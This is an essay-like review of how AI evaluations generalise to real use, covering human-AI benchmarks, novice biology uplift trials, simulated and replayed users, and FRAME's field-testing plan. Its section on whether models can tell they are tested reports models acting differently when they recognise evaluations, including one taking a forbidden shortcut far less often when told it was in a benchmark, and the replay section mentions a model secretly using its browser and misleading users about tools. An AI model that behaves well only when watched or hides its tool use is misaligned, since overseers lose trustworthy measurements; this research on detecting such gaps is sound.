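Medical self-assessment might be an unusually hard case, because patients don't know what a doctor needs to hear. *ChatBench*, by Serina Chang, Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman, tests something that should be much easier. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and put each one 50 times to GPT-4o and to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They also gave the questions to paid online participants, who had to consult one of the models before answering and could copy out the whole question for it.

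Only 34% of conversations followed the benchmark's pattern, in which the person repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers and the person submits that answer. Many people instead asked a related question or left out a number the model needed. Among conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone, GPT-4o had given the participant the right answer in only 36%, so in most of them the participant had no correct answer from the model to accept or reject.

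GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than the other model when the two were tested alone. Its lead fell to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Testing the models alone would have correctly shown a buyer which was better, but it would have badly misled a buyer deciding whether GPT-4o was worth ten times the price.

Adding a person sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. With GPT-4o, participants did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. With Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. This variation makes it even clearer that no constant can correct the score of a model tested alone.

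However, about half of the discrepancy came from the required answer format rather than the absence of users. Leaderboards often require a model to reply with a single letter, A to D, and scores from that method differed from participants' scores by 21 points on average. When the researchers let the models answer freely and then extracted the answer, still without users, the difference fell to 10 points.

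Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data from 667 of the participants to estimate each person's ability to answer questions alone and, separately, with a model. The two abilities were related, but how well people worked alone did not predict at least 38% of the variation in how well they worked with a model. People whose messages showed that they were thinking about what the model knew did better with it, but no better alone.

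This makes it harder for the benefits office to reweight the vendor's results by kind of user, since it would also have to measure how good its users are with chatbots.

Riedl and Weidmann also report that people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, whereas *ChatBench* reports that they usually did worse. The two analyses draw on the same experiment but disagree, apparently because they use different scores for the model alone. Readers should check how researchers tested the model alone before accepting any claim about how much users add or lose.

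### Novices in a biology laboratory

Both experiments used short tasks that people completed on a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) spent eight weeks following 153 people with little laboratory experience. Language models score very well on biology benchmarks, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous work. The researchers set five laboratory tasks that together stand in for the process of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available partway through.

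Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). People with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

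This result supports only limited conclusions, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to models made completing the core sequence 1.3 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. They greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, but the trial does not rule out the relative benefit they expected.

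The trial also doesn't measure how much performance is lost when people use a model, because a language model can't do laboratory work by itself, so there is no model-only score for comparison. It tests a longer inference, from a model's ability to answer questions about biology to its ability to help someone do laboratory work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) directly compared novices using models with novices working without them and with the models alone, on computer-based tasks that took up to 13 hours. Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models alone often did better than novices using them, scoring 49% against 25% on one molecular biology test.

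The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices using models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants found questions from that exam posted online, so the exception may not be real. The study also had only 57 participants.

Both biology studies involved novices using similar models at about the same time, but the benefit was large on the computer and uncertain in the laboratory. The studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that adding users to a computer-based test is not enough if the task is still a proxy for physical work.

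### Whether better models will close the gap

Most of this evidence comes from models that companies have since replaced, and nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with models from 2026. Logs of ordinary use are also out of date. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports no known public data from the newest models comparable to WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, so it uses newly generated replies to old messages.

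Some evidence suggests the gap will grow. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. When the person was better at the task than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. As models overtake people at more tasks, more pairs will fall into the second group. In one study, doctors who used GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

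The Oxford figures show why giving models more medical knowledge might not help users much. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants identified one in at most 34.5% of cases, about half as often. If a new model named a relevant condition in every conversation and people used its suggestions at the same rate, only about half would answer correctly. This estimate is rough because some participants would have thought of a relevant condition without help, and a model that made fewer wrong suggestions would be easier to follow.

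A model that asks better questions might do more. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned users of a symptom-checking chatbot to five styles of conversation. In four of them, the chatbot drew out more information, for example with follow-up questions, and its accuracy was about 28% higher on average than in the fifth, where users decided what to mention. This addresses one problem in the Oxford transcripts, patients leaving out symptoms, but not another, patients ignoring good suggestions. Newer models have not entirely solved the first problem. In an example from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which uses simulated users, the information GPT-6 Sol obtained still depended on what the user volunteered.

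So the gap may well shrink, but a rising benchmark score would be poor evidence that it has. A benchmark that supplies every relevant fact at the start doesn't measure whether a model would ask about a missing one. Two chatbots could score the same on it even if one routinely asked claimants about their rent and the other guessed.

### What tests without users can still show

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments against a similar complaint. He argued that experimenters often want to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, rather than to predict everyday life, as critics assume. An artificial result can also be interesting because it shows what can happen, even if it rarely does. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a language model can find a new mathematical proof does not need to recruit typical users.

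Mook was right about such experiments, but his defence only covers people who do not intend to generalise. A vendor who quotes 82% to a benefits office does intend to generalise, and the argument against tests run without users is about claims like the vendor's.

Mook also pointed out that artificial conditions sometimes make a generalisation stronger. If a chatbot gives bad advice when it has all the facts in good order, there is little reason to expect better advice when a claimant supplies half of them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports such a test of a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Some real patients would ignore such advice and call an ambulance, so the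 figure doesn't measure how many people would be harmed. It is still a good reason for concern, and much stronger evidence than a perfect score on the same cases would have been that the tool is safe.

Safety decisions raise a different problem for the critics, because a government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon cares less about the average novice than about the most capable person who might try. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A test of the model alone may look better suited to these decisions, on the assumption that users can fail to use some of a model's ability but can't add to it.

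That assumption is false. People using Llama-3.1-8B did better than the model alone on 44% of the *ChatBench* questions. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people who answered questions with a model that looks things up in documents did better than the model alone, at all three model sizes tested. Users bring their own knowledge and can consult several models, so the score a model gets alone is not an upper limit on what people can do with it. A high score may be enough to justify precautions, but a low score does not show that they are unnecessary. To show that, evaluators would need to watch skilled and determined people attempt the tasks with the model.

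Fixed tests are more practical than trials because anyone can repeat them cheaply and give every model exactly the same questions. The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in 2026, when much newer models were available. Even with 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on a result near 50% is about 4 points either way, so a trial of that size would easily miss a 3-point difference between two chatbots that a fixed test could detect with more questions.

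This makes fixed tests good for checking whether a model has changed. The benefits office could run one after every update and investigate if the score fell. But no matter how often it ran the *ChatBench* questions through both models, it would not learn how much closer their scores are when people use the models.

The argument applies least well to AI agents that work by themselves. If an agent sorts a backlog of claims overnight, no claimant is there to leave out a symptom or misread a reply. Companies are giving agents more and more work of this kind. But an official still has to instruct the agent and decide how to use the results, and either step can go wrong much as the Oxford conversations did. *IDRBench* (2026) compared seven models that wrote research reports, first autonomously and then with the chance to ask for clarification. The models' ranking changed, so the model that works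 best alone is not necessarily the best at finding out what someone wants.

An agent also has a setting, which in the benefits office includes duplicate records, letters scanned upside down and colleagues who edit the same file. Because the files and software are already on a computer, evaluators can reproduce much of this setting there, far more faithfully than they can reproduce a worried claimant. An in-silico test of an agent could therefore have high ecological validity if its designers copied the office's real records, including the mistakes. If they tidied the records first, the test would have the same fault as the vendor's neatly worded questions.

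## Simulated users, replayed conversations and models that recognise a test

The benefits office can't recruit several hundred claimants every time its vendor updates the chatbot, so evaluators have looked for cheaper ways to make tests on a computer more realistic. Some have a language model play the user. Others take people's conversations with an old model and have the new model write the next reply. Both methods restore something that a list of fixed questions leaves out, but neither helps much if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

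### Building and checking a simulated user

The simplest simulated users, like the simulated patients in the Oxford trial, are language models with written instructions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents. One model writes the customer's messages from a short description of a task, such as returning part of an order. The agent replies, consults the shop's database and changes records as the shop's policies allow. It passes if the database ends up exactly as it should and its replies contain the required information.

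A more elaborate version imitates a particular person. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, took real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on things such as web apps and games, and extracted from each a profile of what the person wanted, how they wrote and when they would be satisfied. The simulated user opens with the person's original message. It then gives feedback or stops, based on the profile, the conversation so far and the agent's work.

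Developers can also train a model to write like customers. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, did so with 87,677 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real, and rated the best model's conversations about as realistic as real ones. But a classifier trained to separate the two was right 97.7% of the time. The model had written both sides of these conversations, so the support worker's lines may have helped the classifier. When the model wrote a single customer message in a real chat, the classifier's accuracy fell to 77.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

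A simulated user can write like a real customer and still approve broken work. To find out whether existing checks catch such problems, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, for example by changing the user's goal, making the user stop early or telling it to be lenient with one agent. Checks adapted from four earlier studies caught six, six, five and none of the faults. All four sets missed the leniency, although it changed the agents' ranking, which is what a buyer wants from such a test. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but they designed these after seeing what the others had missed.

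They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that behaved most like the original users did not come closest to the reference ranking of agents. As with the neuropsychologists' memory tests, closer resemblance did not mean better prediction.

### Real and simulated customers on the same tasks

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators facing the same agent. The simulated customers were mostly too easy to serve. As a simulator, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas a real customer might say only that she needed help with a return. The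 agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them.

To score likeness on a habit such as politeness, the researchers divided twice the smaller percentage by the sum of the two:

2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 0.48, or 48 out of 100

They averaged scores like this with scores for task outcomes and for how users rated the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

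Four models trained to imitate people or play characters instead made the agent look worse than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think these models failed to follow complicated instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, belongs to a family of models trained on real conversations with assistants. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that this family also lowered assistants' apparent performance in its developers' tests, but attributes the drop to greater realism, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. A lower score could result from a more realistic simulated user or a more confused one, so evaluators need a comparison with people to tell which.

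τ-bench's marking also often disagreed with participants' judgements, a problem that more realistic simulated customers would not have fixed. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes.

Seshadri and colleagues asked which people simulated users resemble. They recruited about 40 participants for most groups, defined by age and by dialect or country, and used 18 retail tasks at six difficulty levels. They based the levels on the agent's earlier success rate with a simulated user, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, so its average success rate with the simulated user was 50% by design.

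| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The last column averages the size of the gap at each level of difficulty, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Among US participants of all ages, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of those it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because five simulated runs are too few to estimate a task's difficulty reliably and each level had only three tasks.

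The difference between the American dialects was statistically significant, unlike the differences between countries, and it widened with age. Among participants aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though there were only 22 people in the African American Vernacular English group. A simulation can therefore be about right for one group of claimants and far too optimistic for another.

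The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated ones but only 24.5% of the human ones. People misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it more often than simulated users did. An office that relied on the simulation might spend money correcting the chatbot when its claimants needed clearer instructions.

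A simulator that matches people's habits on average may still not react as they do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' real next messages with simulated ones in 1,777 WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

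Its objections depended much more on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time when an AI judge rated the assistant's position correct and 49% when the judge rated it wrong. It sometimes objected even when the assistant agreed with the claim the simulator was supposed to hold. This simulator would be a poor way to test whether a chatbot gives in to someone who is confidently mistaken, because it pushes back more often when the chatbot is wrong. Two Claude simulators changed their behaviour about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often, so "too cooperative" does not describe every simulator. Showing the GPT simulator examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but did not make it react more like them.

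Differences like these affect the product when developers train it with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two assistants, one trained with a role-playing model and the other with a model that had learned from real users. The first earned higher rewards from the simulator it trained with, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 58.1% for the second. Tests with simulators the assistants had not trained with showed the same difference, so simulated users can partly predict real users' preferences when developers haven't tuned the product to those simulators.

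Simulated users can make a test more ecologically valid by asking follow-up questions, leaving out facts and showing impatience. They support external validity only for the kinds of people they have been compared with. They provide almost no evidence about consequences, because no real claimant misses a payment or stops calling as a result of the test.

### Replaying real conversations

Replay avoids inventing users by starting from what people have already typed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain how OpenAI uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

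1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Delete what followed and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to check each reply for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools it used.
4. Treat the share of replies with each behaviour as a forecast of its rate after release.
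5. After the release, apply the same checks to real traffic and compare.

A random sample of traffic comes close to Brunswik's representative design because it contains each situation about as often as it occurs, including situations nobody would have thought to test. Handwritten test questions cover only the situations their writers think of, and a collection of prompts that caused trouble before overrepresents problem cases.

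Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's older test, built from difficult prompts, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4 overall, replay was no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would secretly use its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

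Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code as it stood at the time, among other aids. A second model then compared each simulated session with a real one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A perfect imitation would give 50%.

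Replay can't show how users would have answered the new model. Suppose the old chatbot asked a claimant whether she rented her home, and she typed "yes, £600". If the new chatbot gives a full answer without asking, "yes, £600" no longer makes sense as the next message. She might instead have accepted the answer or mentioned that her partner had just moved out. Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating further turns in early experiments, but they were forecasting faults in single replies. An office that wants to know how many claimants finish their claims needs the rest of the conversation. A simulated user can supply it, as in the sessions that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed, but then the simulated user's faults affect the test results.

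The old model also affects how the conversations begin, because people phrase their questions to suit the system they know. If a better chatbot attracts claimants who used to telephone, their enquiries will be missing from last month's logs.

OpenAI acknowledges that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with outsiders. Williams and colleagues tried the public WildChat conversations instead. With these, they still correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave more often, but their estimates of misbehaviour rates were less accurate than those from recent private traffic.

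Replay improves ecological validity by sampling real situations, and developers can test external validity directly by comparing its forecasts with what happened after release. It provides little evidence about consequential validity, because it stops before anyone acts on the model's reply.

### Whether the model can tell

Bronfenbrenner asked whether a study's subjects experience their environment as the investigator assumes they do. Evaluators can similarly ask whether a model responds to a test as it would to ordinary use, without assuming that the model experiences anything.

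Suppose the benefits chatbot invents a rule in 2% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 10% of all others. Suppose also that it classifies 99% of the vendor's test conversations and 5% of real conversations as tests.

Test: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 2.1%

Use: 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.6%

The vendor would report a rate less than a quarter of the true one. The reported rate could also be too high, if a model behaved worse in situations it took to be imaginary. But if the chatbot invented rules equally often in both kinds of conversation, recognising the test would not distort the rate. Evaluators therefore need to know how well a model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour.

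Most research has measured whether models can recognise a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic attempt in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The highest area under the curve was 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For transcripts of agents at work, it reached 0.95.

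Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve newer models and 746 transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. However, such scores may partly measure writing style. Transcripts of real use come from various models, and every model that judged them rated those written by Claude as more like real use. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgements. The effect remained when a different model rewrote up to the last nine messages.

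Replayed conversations are much less recognisable as tests than traditional tests are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests. The clues were usually obvious, such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people who were trying out the model or doing homework. The rate for replayed conversations was at most 2.6 times that.

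Asking a model to spot tests shows what it can do when prompted, which may be more than it does unprompted. Li and colleagues add that nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly. Developers can instead look for signs of test recognition in a model's reasoning or internal activity, but recognition doesn't always appear in the written reasoning.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, suggest that recognition is increasing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. In automated safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company found signs in the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice.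 These signs appeared in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post that reports these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

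The most direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to change only the clue that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude models had the chance to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Still, it shows that a "modest" effect in one model does not guarantee a modest effect in the next.

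Test recognition has already affected what developers publish. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, it left out full results from three extreme scenarios. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested that the company did not trust the results to represent the real situations.

A scenario that no model can distinguish from real use would satisfy Bronfenbrenner's definition, but it might not be representative. For example, an evaluator could write a convincing enquiry about a benefit that very few people receive. The scenario could also differ from real use in ways that models miss, just as Veyret and colleagues' volunteers missed differences that a classifier found.

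### Cheap realism or a small field study

Defenders of these methods can reply that a very realistic test on a computer is more useful than a field study too small to detect anything, and they are right about rare faults in a system's replies. A fault that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 35 times in 100,000 accurately replayed conversations, but a field study with 200 conversations would have only about a 7% chance of including one. A replay of one million conversations would probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million, but no small field study would find it either.

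A large simulation can give a precise but wrong estimate of what users achieve. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, the simulator that most overestimated the agent's success rate put it 14 points too high, and more runs would not have reduced that error. A random sample of 100 people would usually have come within about 9 points of the true rate. Even a sample of a dozen would have had a typical error of only about 14 points, the same as the simulator's.

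If a better simulator had an error of 5 points, an office would need a field study of more than 90 people to match its accuracy. But a simulator's error is unknown until someone compares it with people like those who will use the system. A small field study can also be biased, for example if only confident claimants volunteer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents' ranking changes. The benefits office could adapt this by replaying several thousand of last month's enquiries to look for wrong answers, and using simulated claimants to find where conversations break down. It could then spend most of its recruiting budget on the claimants the simulation is likely to represent worst, such as those who write in a second language, instead of on another sample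 of confident ones.

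## What situated observation is claimed to strengthen

Records of the benefits chatbot's conversations might show that a claimant asked about housing costs, received a correct answer and typed nothing more. Unlike someone reading those records, an observer sitting beside her would know whether she understood the answer and finished her claim, or gave up and joined the queue at the counter.

Situated observation means watching an activity over time in its natural setting and paying attention to its physical, social and organisational surroundings. It grew out of ethnography, in which anthropologists live among the people they study and record both what those people do and what they say about it. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers began using the method in offices and control rooms, partly to understand why new computer systems fitted the work there so badly. Christian Heath and Paul Luff,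 for example, watched staff in a London Underground control room. The staff often coordinated their response to a late train without briefing one another, because they overheard each other's conversations and acted on them. Such habits seldom appear in written procedures, so a designer who relied on the procedures might have put the staff in separate rooms.

An observer in the benefits office might see an official rely on the chatbot by pasting its draft into a letter unread, or check the draft by looking up the rule before using it. Staff might have learned to work around the chatbot's poor handling of couples by entering them as two single people, which would look like ordinary use in the chatbot's records. The observer might also see a claimant abandon the chatbot and phone her brother instead.

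### The plan for FRAME

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) makes the fullest recent argument for collecting this kind of evidence about AI. Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters set out its plan in a March 2026 white paper. Schwartz, who also led the *Reality Check* paper, was a forensic scientist at the US Secret Service and later worked on AI risk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the interview *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), she complains that most evaluations in effect "give the system a survey" and mark its answers. She would rather know whether people who receive a false answer copy it or notice that something is wrong.

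Schwartz and Waters use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people use AI, including how they word requests, interpret and adapt the answers, and fit the tool around their goals and constraints. Test designers usually remove this variety to compare models on equal terms, whereas FRAME is meant to measure it. The plan also distinguishes three layers of evidence: abstract knowledge of what a model can do in principle, detailed contextual knowledge of one place and the people in it, and cumulative systematic knowledge that applies across many places. Schwartz and Waters think many organisations already have benchmark scores and local experience but lack a systematic way to turn them into evidence for a decision.

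FRAME proposes gathering that evidence in a "testing sandbox", a controlled environment in which thousands of people work remotely through realistic tasks with an AI system. They may use the system as they like or ignore it. They then annotate their own sessions, noting where they became confused, changed an answer or switched to another tool. Software logs how many steps they took and whether they overrode the system's recommendations. A program also runs the same scenarios with scripted messages to show how the system performs under ideal conditions.

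Human raters and a language model both label the panel sessions and the scripted sessions, using the same scoring guides. The four sets of results help separate differences in scoring from differences in how people used the system, which are easy to confuse. Suppose human raters find that panelists abandoned the chatbot in 30% of sessions, and the language model finds abandonment in 15% of the same sessions. The difference must come from the scoring, since the sessions are identical. But if human raters find more misleading answers in the panel sessions than in the scripted ones, the cause is how people used the system. The effect of the answer format in *ChatBench* shows why this is worth doing.

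A "metrics hub" would turn the results into indicators in six families: how much people use a system, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and longer-term effects on culture and society. FRAME would publish some of these regularly and sell access to more detailed results.

The white paper makes its claims about validity in a table comparing tests run entirely on a computer with FRAME's approach, which it calls *in situ*.

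| Kind of validity | Weakness of computer-only tests, according to FRAME | How FRAME says it strengthens validity |
|---|---|---|
| Content and construct | They use abstract stand-ins, such as perplexity | Metrics based on observed behaviour and stakeholders' goals |
| Ecological | Isolated prompts do not reflect real workflows | Realistic scenarios and situated observation |
| Consequential | They miss how outputs change outcomes over time | Tracking whether use creates value or shifts burdens |
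| External | Lessons from one test set often fail to carry over | Testing across diverse groups and settings at scale |

Virginia State University's Center for Responsible AI hosts FRAME, and Civitaas Insights, a company that Schwartz co-founded, manages it. Schwartz is FRAME's director, and Waters directs it for the university. The project grew out of a working group that the non-profit Humane Intelligence started in 2024. Organisations can pay for trials of particular systems (a benefits chatbot is one of the white paper's examples), specialised panels, or a licence to use the results. FRAME says sponsors may pose questions but have no control over methods, analysis or publication. The people making the case for this kind of evidence also plan to sell it, which is common in testing but gives outsiders a reason to want results.

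FRAME has so far published more about its methods than about any AI system. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, September 2026) sets out a six-stage procedure for such evaluations, from asking stakeholders what worries them to monitoring a system after its introduction. It illustrates the procedure with an imaginary school chatbot and reports no trial. The project's web page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, describes its aims, leadership and membership but lists no evaluation results, so the claims in the table currently rest on the design.

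### Whether the sandbox is a natural setting

The claim about constructs is reasonable, since asking teachers or claimants what they worry about helps evaluators avoid measuring something irrelevant. But observed behaviour still needs interpretation. In the school example, the worry is that teachers will rely too much on the chatbot, and evaluators count how often a teacher reviews the quizzes it writes. A teacher may skip the review because she is careless, or because she checked the first fifty quizzes and found them all sound. The count is the same in both cases, but only the careless teacher relies too much on the chatbot. To tell the two cases apart, evaluators would also need to know how good the quizzes were and what the teacher knew about them.

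A more basic problem with the claim about ecological validity is that FRAME's glossary defines situated observation as watching activity directly in its natural setting, but its panelists work remotely, on tasks FRAME designed, in recreated workflows. Many use proxy scenarios, which replace the real tasks with easier or safer ones. A panelist playing a claimant does not lose her rent money if she misunderstands an answer, and she may be at a quiet desk with nobody waiting behind her.

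Schwartz and Waters have replies to this. For example, researchers cannot ethically cause severe emotional dependence on a chatbot in order to study it, so they need a safer scenario that involves the same mechanisms. Recreating workflows also lets FRAME avoid handling an organisation's private data. To keep the tasks realistic, FRAME would consult people in the sector and recruit suitable panelists, such as qualified nurses or civil servants. CIRCLE's wording is more modest than the table's, since it refers to settings that "approximate everyday life".

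These are good reasons for using a sandbox, but someone has to check that it reproduces the features that affect the result. Waters, in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, warns that a poorly chosen proxy can lead developers to optimise for the wrong outcome. One of her examples is WMDP, a benchmark that tests knowledge related to dangerous weapons without testing the most hazardous knowledge itself. WMDP does not measure whether such knowledge lets a model help a novice in a laboratory, and the trial by Hong and colleagues left that question open. FRAME could check its proxies by comparing sandbox results with a sponsor's pilot of the same system. Under the white paper, sponsors may make that comparison but do not have to publish it.

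Panelists also know they are being studied. Asking them to record whether they checked an answer may prompt them to check it, which would make over-reliance look rarer than it is. The session logs are a partial safeguard, because they can show that a panelist accepted a recommendation but not that she first asked a friend.

Self-reports can mislead even when people are candid. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes an experiment in which 162 American online workers used a chatbot for three tasks after seeing a web page that introduced it. The researchers varied the introduction independently of the model behind the chatbot, and some participants saw a page that oversold it. Ratings reflected what people expected more than how the model performed. FRAME asks panelists to describe events instead of rating quality, which should help, though "the chatbot saved me time" is partly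 a judgement too. Schwartz and colleagues similarly think that surveys asking executives to estimate the returns from AI are more likely to capture expectations than real changes in how people work.

### What happened and what the tool caused

FRAME supports its claim about consequential validity by tracking whether AI creates value or shifts burdens. These are effects of using the system, not of using its scores. Observation can be very useful for finding them. If the benefits chatbot saves each official ten minutes but makes each claimant spend twenty more, a test of its answers will show neither effect. An observer may notice the claimants' lost time even if nobody had planned to measure it.

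It is harder to show that the chatbot caused what the observer saw. Claimants who take twenty minutes with the chatbot might have taken ten or forty without it. FRAME's paired design doesn't settle this, because its scripted runs involve no people and so can't show what claimants would have done without the chatbot.

Because panelists may ignore the AI, comparing those who used it with those who did not can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 panelists try to complete a benefits claim. Half are confident with forms and half are not, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's result.

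| | Number | Complete the claim | Use the chatbot | Users who complete | Non-users who complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 500 | 80% | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| Not confident | 500 | 40% | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 60% | 500 | 360 | 240 |

Of the 500 people who used the chatbot, 360 (72%) completed the claim, compared with 240 (48%) of the 500 who did not use it. A useless chatbot appears to raise completion by 24 percentage points because confident people were more likely to try it. Adding panelists would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. If evaluators had recorded confidence, they could compare users and non-users with the same level of confidence and see that the difference was zero. They can't do this for a cause they haven't thought to record, which is why random assignment is valuable.

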